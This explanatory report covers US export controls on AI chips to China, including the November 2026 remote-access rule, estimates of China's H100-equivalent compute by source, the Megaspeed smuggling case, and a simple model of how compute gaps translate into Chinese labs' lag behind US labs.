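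### November 2026: renting chips abroad

All these rules governed where chips went and who owned them. A Chinese lab could still rent the same chips over the internet from another company's data center, for example in Malaysia. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power this way was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

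BIS changed its policy in November 2026, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. He did so amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written itself, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

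**Data centers.** Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The same applies if the data center serves companies from Macau or from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so the rule includes foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

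"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000. For H100s or H200s, the calculation is

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

For B200s, the threshold is about 334 chips. A data center would pass it long before it had enough chips to pretrain a frontier model. Smaller customers, such as a university group renting a few dozen chips, would not normally reach it.

The threshold applies to a single data center or to a group of "linked" ones, which share resources and work as a unit. Based on Morrison Foerster's summary of this provision, a Chinese lab could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites without any site needing a license. Training one large model across such sites would be difficult, but the lab could use them for separate experiments or to answer customers' questions.

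The rule restricts the movement of the physical chip according to its intended use, rather than treating rental itself as an export, and it counts a later change of use as a new transfer. A data center that imported chips for European customers therefore needs a license once it rents enough of them to a Chinese lab, even if it bought the chips from someone else. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". Operators who relied on the older BIS advice have an obvious argument against those claims.

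BIS will review these license applications case by case. That is more lenient than its policy on sales, under which a Chinese company that wants to own advanced chips in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows, because it considers them less dangerous. This exemption may be hard to enforce, since a company such as ByteDance could use the same chips for recommendations and for training language models.

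Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Customers with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without a license for each shipment, but a Malaysian competitor cannot. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials, and the Commerce Department may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them.

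**Foundries.** The third part covers chips that a foundry, or contract manufacturer, makes for the companies that design them. In 2024 researchers found processor dies made by TSMC in Huawei's AI chips, although US rules barred TSMC from making them for Huawei. BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires a foundry to presume that any chip made with an advanced process is a restricted data center chip. The foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer is on an approved or authorized list, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion).

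The November rule leaves fewer of these options to designers that are not approved or authorized. The restrictions apply if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in a country that now faces a license requirement for advanced chips. A little-known design firm in Singapore, for example, may no longer be able to rely on a packaging company's transistor count. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through a front company in a third country.

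The rule also formally repeals most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule (BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025), including its unenforced control on model weights.

### When the November rule takes effect

Press reports differed on the starting date. BIS released the text on November 16, and the Associated Press reported that it took effect immediately, in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Under the text itself, the rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, which was November 19. All its main parts began that day, but existing arrangements have more time:

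| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | The data center control, the license requirement for five countries, the stricter foundry checks and the repeal |
| 30-day grace period | Some shipments that were already on their way may be completed under the old rules |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments close |
| February 17, 2027 | Data centers that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies must have a license to continue |

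The last date follows from the rule's 90-day deadline. Operators must have the license by then, so a pending application may not be enough. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so they could lose their supply of new chips. The rule is an "interim final rule", so it is already binding, but BIS can revise it after reading the comments.

### Bills in Congress

A future administration could reverse the November rule, just as this one repealed the Diffusion Rule. Congress could make the policy more durable by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to computing power used over the internet. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in 2025, and ABC News reports that the House has passed it. The bill would also give BIS clearer authority, since the agency would no longer have to connect each rental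 to the movement of a chip.

Members introduced several other bills in the same Congress. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. The GAIN AI Act would have given US customers priority over buyers in China for scarce chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can review large arms sales. Any of these bills that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse unless a member reintroduces it.

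## How much restricted computing power reaches Chinese labs anyway?

By early 2026 Chinese companies could probably use the computing power of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. About half of it came from chips that US law barred them from importing. The total comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. ChinaTalk added up the chips that Chinese companies bought legally, got through smugglers, or rented abroad, and those made in China.

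Computing power here is measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), meaning a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. An H20 counts as 0.15 and a B200 as about 2.3, based on the performance figures in the previous section. The unit does not account for memory speed or software, so it reflects a chip's usefulness for training better than its usefulness for answering users' questions.

### Chips bought legally

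Analysts know most about legal purchases, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. ChinaTalk estimates about 460,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000:

| Chip | Number bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (before October 2022) | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD chips | 35,500 | 22,000 |

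The H20s are worth much more for running models than this table suggests. An H20 reads its memory faster than an H100 does, so if memory speed were the measure, the same chips would count as

1,495,000 × 4,000 / 3,350 ≈ 1.8 million H100s

The count leaves out the H200s that the US government began to license in 2026. According to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), US regulators approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. Each H200 counts as one H100e. If the 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported in Hong Kong exist and enter the mainland, they will more than double China's legal stock.

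### Smuggled chips

Smugglers typically have a company outside China order the servers, then ship them on under false papers. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (October 2026) described servers that the shipper had declared as electric components. Once the chips are in China, dealers can sell them without breaking Chinese law, and many advertise. Researchers for CNAS (2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

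The cases investigators can document shipment by shipment are tiny by comparison. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found 56 restricted chips in six months of purchasing records from Chinese universities and research institutes. These figures are a minimum because C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the records.

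Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most careful estimate of the total, 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI examined both the selling and buying sides of the trade.

On the export side, Epoch AI added up the public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100e. Half of that comes from one indictment, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. They explicitly allege only that $510 million of servers arrived there. Epoch AI lowered the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that journalists and investigators detect between 10 and 80 percent of the trade, with a median of 25 percent.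 The true total would be four times the detected amount if they catch 25 percent of the trade, but only a quarter larger if they catch 80 percent. The median estimate was 530,000 H100e.

On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for companies that smuggle chips for their own use. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100e.

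Other estimates are similar. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. These estimates partly depend on each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese dealers largely from CNAS.

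### What trade statistics add

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, has published a higher figure. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity in total.

Their public evidence is customs records. China records 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. China classifies imports by where they were made, while Taiwan classifies exports by where they are shipped. If a Taiwanese factory sends a server to Malaysia and a Malaysian company sends it on to China, the server appears in China's imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's exports to China.

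The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, so Nanos and colleagues divided the value of the Malaysian and Indonesian shipments by the number of units. They got $350,000 to $450,000 per server, a price that only AI servers reach. The average price rose sharply in 2026. They estimate this trade at $11 billion or more for the year.

The prices are good evidence that many of these servers contain AI chips, but not of which chips. Licensed H200s could account for part of the mismatch, because chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States to reach China. That route would not explain servers arriving from Malaysia or Indonesia, but Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source, and legal and illegal shipments would be hard to tell apart there. Malaysia also has its own server industry. TrendForce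 (2025) reported that Supermicro's new plant in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, could ship up to 5,000 server racks a month. The 75-to-1 ratio is so large mainly because Taiwan reports very few direct sales, which makes it a poor guide to quantity. The 1.5-gigawatt figure also relies on private sources that outsiders cannot check.

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap, although two countries' trade records rarely match exactly.

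By a rough conversion, the SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimates may not differ much. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, and a B200 uses about 2 kilowatts. At those rates, SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.1 million H100s or 750,000 B200s, equivalent to 1.1 to 1.7 million H100e. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e covers only the period through the end of 2025. If smugglers' customers got as much computing power per dollar in 2026 as in the Supermicro case, $11 billion bought them another 620,000 H100e, bringing the total to about 1.3 million, which is within the SemiAnalysis range.

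### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, rents out computing power for training AI models. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia cataloged servers containing about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allowed for anywhere from none to all of the other 50,000 having gone to China. C4ADS found Megaspeed's ownership opaque and thought that its ultimate owners might have ties to China.

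US officials began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips (Faisal 2026, *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*). Little happened in public until November 2026, when leaks emerged about Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes subsequent reports alleging that the Commerce Department had paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and that it had delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted it to act.

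After Jensen Huang resigned, the Commerce and Justice departments announced that Justice was now leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. On November 23 Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, and within hours Commerce posted its decision to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Companies on this list need a license to buy US technology, and Commerce will normally refuse Megaspeed one. Commerce also listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, several of them Megaspeed affiliates.

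BIS justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" that the companies were diverting advanced chips or would start to. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not state that any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Jensen Huang told the Senate in early December that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia had previously said that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", in a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware. Huang said the company had complied with export controls. In his prepared remarks, he denied giving Alice Huang confidential information and said he had not believed she was a spy. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen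 Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed remains under criminal investigation.

### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad that they could not import. ChinaTalk estimates that they had remote access to about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk started with data centers that Chinese companies had built or arranged in Southeast Asia, the largest of which is a ByteDance project with the US cloud company Oracle in Johor. It then added estimates for the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports, and multiplied the total by a factor to account for unreported rentals.

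How much computing power Chinese firms use through remote access is largely a guess. ChinaTalk asked the four biggest US cloud companies how much of their capacity serves Chinese firms, and none would answer. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI compute, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*. ChinaTalk puts the share at 36 percent.

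Single deals can be very large. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a data center in Malaysia was installing about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance's use, costing more than $2.5 billion. If these chips perform like B200s, they provide the computing power of roughly 82,000 H100s, more than all the A100s China bought legally.

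A Chinese lab that rents a whole cluster abroad only has to deliver its training data once, because during training the chips mainly exchange data with one another. Slow data transfer between China and the data center is therefore not a convincing reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that such a lab can train large models on rented chips. In March 2025, engineers flew from China to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report retold by Fortune (2025). Their company had previously rented the servers through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore tightened its checks, the Malaysian operator asked the company to register a business in Malaysia instead, Tom's Hardware reported.

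This source of computing power may now be shrinking, because the November rule requires a license to supply chips to data centers with large Chinese customers. According to Nanos and colleagues, by early December operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects.

### DeepSeek's own chips

DeepSeek has said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. US officials and press reports later alleged that the company was also using Blackwell chips, but published no technical evidence.

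In November 2026, Will DePue of Unemployment Labs found such evidence in the published weights of DeepSeek's V4 models. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, which the chip computes from a starting number called a seed. The chip divides this job among its cores, so the arrangement of the numbers depends on how many cores it has. Training changes the weights but leaves traces of their initial values, so DePue searched for the combination of seed and chip layout that best reproduced those traces. V4-Flash matched a chip with 148 cores, the number in Nvidia's B200 and B300, and V4-Pro matched one with 152, the number in the GB200 and GB300. All four are Blackwell chips. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

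DePue estimates that training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with a range of 750 to 6,000 chips. The same calculation for V3 gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the number DeepSeek disclosed.

This is strong evidence that someone created V4's initial weights on Blackwell chips, and it would be odd to then train the model on other chips. But it does not show where the chips were. If DeepSeek rented them in Malaysia, for example, it may not have broken US law. If they were in China, someone probably smuggled them, since nobody has reported a US license to export Blackwells there. Nvidia's assurance that it complied with export controls does not rule out smuggling, because smugglers can buy from Nvidia's customers. DePue also found Blackwell traces in recent models from Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, but not in the newest models he could check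 from Alibaba, Z.ai or Tencent.

### Chips made in China

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had made chips with the combined computing power of about 904,000 Nvidia H100s, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei's Ascend chips account for about 700,000 of that total, and Alibaba's chip unit is second with about 70,000.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will ship the equivalent of about 23 million H100s that year, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about one-seventh the rated computing power. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic.

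Many of these "Chinese-made" chips depend on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, found high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix as well as TSMC's processor dies. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of HBM before the December 2024 controls. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. It breaks down Huawei's production for the year by the memory each chip uses:

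| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese companies can make | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. That would still be about 1 million H100 equivalents a year by then.

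Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Even so, its large data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Software is another weakness, especially for training. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. Running a finished model is easier. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Even if DeepSeek trains only on Nvidia chips, serving customers on Ascend chips can free more of the Nvidia chips for training.

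### Adding up the sources

ChinaTalk's figures for the four sources, mostly covering chips acquired through 2025, are:

| Source | Best estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,030,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
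| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

Smuggled and rented chips together make up 52 percent of ChinaTalk's total. Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate would raise that share to 55 percent and the total to about 3 million.

A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, worked backward from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models and also got about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared notes only after finishing. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that about 10 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in China. That is close to ChinaTalk's total without rentals, which is about 9 percent of the world's 20 million H100e. But ChinaTalk took much of its data on legal sales and Chinese chips from Epoch AI, so these two figures are not fully independent.

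Rental was probably the largest source at the start of 2026, though its lead over Chinese-made chips is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. The ranking may already have changed. Huawei's expected output for 2026 would nearly double the stock of Chinese-made chips, while the November rule makes renting harder. Smuggling also appears to have grown in 2026. If the licensed H200s in Hong Kong cross the border, legal purchases could exceed a million H100e.

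## Does a shortage of chips slow Chinese labs down?

Leaders of Chinese labs think so. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says China's AI industry is six to 18 months behind the US and blames a lack of computing power rather than talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). The difference in computing power is large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or about 60 percent of what all Chinese companies together could use. Google DeepMind had almost as much as OpenAI, and Anthropic had about 1.2 million.

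Yet the best Chinese models trail the best US models by only months, because of how labs use their chips and how quickly everyone's supply is growing.

### How labs use compute

Serving customers takes a large share of a lab's compute. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development (R&D). Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for R&D that year and about $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, according to figures Epoch AI took from press reports.

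R&D includes the final training run, which produces the model that a lab releases, but most of the money goes to earlier work. Researchers try a new method on small models, then on larger ones to see if it still works at scale. They also use existing models to write training examples, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese labs, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax, which had to disclose their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong:

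| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

A lab that follows others already knows which ideas worked, so it should be able to skip many experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai doesn't. The estimates are also rough. MiniMax's share would be about 12 percent without its Hailuo video models.

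A lab can use extra compute to train a larger model on more data, give the model more practice in reinforcement learning, or run more experiments to find better methods. In each case, the more compute a lab has already used, the more it needs for another improvement of the same size, so the ratio between two labs' compute matters more than the difference. CNAS (2025) also expects the advantage to reinforce itself, since a country with more compute can run the experiments that make later training more efficient.

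### What a lab gives up first

When chips are short, research on the next generation of models seems to suffer first. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, guessed that US compute was 10 to 100 times China's, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Lin said US labs were putting a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, while at Qwen "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute".

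These priorities make commercial sense. Customers who can't get an answer will go to a competitor, but nobody outside the lab notices a postponed experiment. Qwen is also part of a cloud company that has promised its customers computing services.

DeepSeek has less of this pressure. Its researchers can spend about half their time on projects of their own choosing, but only if compute is available, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Liang told investors that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips, according to a leaked transcript that he has not confirmed, translated in Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because a researcher can try an idea on a small model with few chips but has to queue for the chips needed to test it on a large one.

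A more severe shortage delays the models themselves. Moonshot releases a major model about every six months, and expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 and missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes both reports to unnamed people familiar with the matter. One of these people blamed Z.ai's delay partly on US labs' safeguards against distillation, and said the new limits on renting chips could push the release into 2027. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which improves on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

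Releasing open weights relieves a lab of some of the work of serving customers, because other companies can run the model on their own chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that Chinese models can now spread through US-built infrastructure. The lab gains users without supplying the compute, but it may earn nothing from them. DeepSeek, for example, makes money from customers who use its own servers but not from companies that download its models.

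In the leaked transcript, Liang said the gap in post-training came mainly from a lack of high-quality labeled data, and that about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on labeling. He thought neither money nor chips could speed this work up much, but that Chinese labs might largely catch up within a year.

### A simple model of the lag

The effect of having less compute can be estimated with a little algebra. Suppose that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of g each year. A US lab reaches the result today using an amount of compute C. After t years, the same result takes only C / g^t. A Chinese lab with r times less compute has C / r, so it reaches the result when g^t = r. The lag in years is therefore

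t = ln(r) / ln(g)

Rhodium Group puts the gap between compute in the United States and compute available to Chinese firms at about six times, so r = 6. For g, the historical rate of improvement that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite is nearly 3. These values give

ln(6) / ln(3) ≈ 1.63 years, or about 20 months

The lag this formula gives is far too long. Epoch AI measured lags that averaged seven months and never exceeded 14. For the formula to give seven months, methods would have to improve about 22-fold a year, or the Chinese lab would have to have about half as much compute as the US lab rather than a sixth.

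The largest error is probably that the formula keeps the Chinese lab's compute constant. It describes a lab that waits for better methods to bring a result within reach of the chips it already has. In reality the lab keeps adding chips. If both labs' compute grows by a factor of k each year, the ratio between them stays the same but the lag becomes

t = ln(r) / ln(g × k)

Compute for training frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. With k = 5, the lag is ln(6) / ln(15), or about eight months. OpenAI's total capacity has grown about fourfold a year, and k = 4 gives about nine months. Both results are close to the measured average, even though the calculation assumes no distillation or theft.

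This explanation works only if Chinese labs' compute has grown nearly as fast as US labs'. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests it has, though it calls this a weak guess. The gap in training compute has widened, but not dramatically.

The close match may still be partly luck, because r = 6 compares countries rather than labs. The five best-resourced US developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The gap between two labs can also be much wider than the gap between their countries. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A tenfold gap would imply a lag of about ten months, and the 23-fold gap between OpenAI's and Z.ai's R&D budgets in the table would imply about 14. But AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind at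 hacking.

Several things could make up the difference:

- **Distillation.** Epoch AI guesses that training on a stronger model's outputs narrows a tenfold compute gap several times over. Even a twofold saving would shorten the ten-month lag to about seven. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that people exaggerate its contribution to Chinese progress.
- **Copying methods.** Followers avoid the cost of approaches that failed. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several labs built their own within months, some with several times less training compute.
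- **Unusually fast progress.** Reasoning was a much larger advance than most, so g may have been well above 3 for a year or two.
- **Flattering tests.** Chinese models do better on some public benchmarks than on harder or private ones, so the measured lag may be too short.

Other errors work in the opposite direction. The formula assumes that Chinese labs learn every new method as soon as US labs do. It also leaves out the share of compute used to serve customers. If that share is half of OpenAI's compute but most of Qwen's, OpenAI's research compute exceeds Qwen's by a larger factor than its total compute does.

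The two versions of the formula also show how much the growth of China's compute matters. If enforcement doubled the gap but let both sides keep growing at the same rate, the lag would increase by ln(2) / ln(15) years, or about three months. If enforcement stopped Chinese labs from adding any chips, they would need 20 months to match today's frontier. They would fall further behind after that because US labs would still be adding chips.

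### Did scarcity make Chinese labs more efficient?

Some Chinese researchers see an advantage in having fewer chips. Lin said at the Beijing conference that rich labs waste chips on training things that turn out to be useless, while a poor lab has to design its algorithms and computing systems together. In the leaked transcript, Liang said US companies take cost less seriously because they don't have to worry about it.

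Chinese labs have developed many efficient designs. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told the same conference that a new training method had doubled how much its model learned from each fragment of text, and that an experimental design processed long texts six to ten times faster. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1. At the usual rate of progress, four months of better methods would have reduced the compute DeepSeek needed by only about 30 percent.

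But an efficient method gives a lab a lasting advantage only if its competitors can't use it. Chinese labs publish many of their methods, and US labs read them. If both sides adopt the same improvement, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. The transformer, the laws that predict how models improve with scale, and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which had far more compute. Some methods also save more on large training runs than on small ones, so labs with more compute gain more from them.

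Chinese labs' behavior is good evidence that they want more chips. They rent chips abroad, and DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell chips that it could not legally have imported without a license. ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors the company needed Huawei's chips less than its larger competitors did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, which have about the computing power of 8,000 H100s.

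With more chips, these labs could still have used the efficient methods they have now, though they might have been less eager to invent them. The shortage could have left a lab better off than six times as much compute would have only if it made the lab's methods at least six times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. Nobody has shown an effect that large. In the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow there, makes the more modest claim that Chinese labs still want better chips but have reorganized their work around the shortage and no longer treat it as a crisis.

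Chinese labs face other obstacles besides a shortage of chips when they pursue research with unpredictable results. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Tencent, said that Chinese teams can usually reproduce an approach within months once someone has proved that it works. Yao thought they were less willing to explore new approaches, and blamed the economy, business conditions and culture. Yao named computing power as a separate bottleneck. Business Today's *Stretched thin* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading US labs through a fundamental breakthrough in the next three to five years below 20 percent.

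### Should the United States tighten the controls?

The argument for tighter controls increasingly depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Labs already use models to write code and run experiments. If models come to do most of the research, a lab with more chips can run more of them, make faster progress and then use the improved models to speed up further. A lead of a few months could then grow even if the compute gap stayed the same.

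Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore think the United States has limited time to use its advantage in compute. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic also argues that self-improving AI is dangerous enough that US labs should limit their own speed, but that they can do so only if China slows down too. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs, so it would benefit commercially from the controls it supports.

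Liang shares some of Amodei's expectations. He told investors that DeepSeek wants each model to help it build the next one faster, and that this could speed up progress. But he expected no sudden threshold. Nvidia's Jensen Huang doesn't expect one either, and sees self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI. If they are right, being a few months ahead when self-improvement arrives will matter less.

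Huang's main objection is that controls encourage China to become self-sufficient. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money to improve its chips and gives programmers a reason to write software for them. The United States then loses sales and, eventually, the ability to threaten to cut China off. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument.

Some of what Huang predicts is happening. DeepSeek buys Huawei chips largely to support a Chinese hardware industry, and Liang expects Nvidia's software advantage to erode. Tao (2026) reports in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that developers have adapted vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, to run DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei systems.

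Supporters of controls reply that Huawei can't replace Nvidia soon, however much business it gets. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed, very generously, that Huawei would make 4 million AI chips in 2027. Even then, Huawei would produce only about 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, down from 5 percent in 2025. David Feith writes in a text published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The main technical obstacle is that China lacks the most advanced lithography machines for printing circuits, and better access to customers does not change that.

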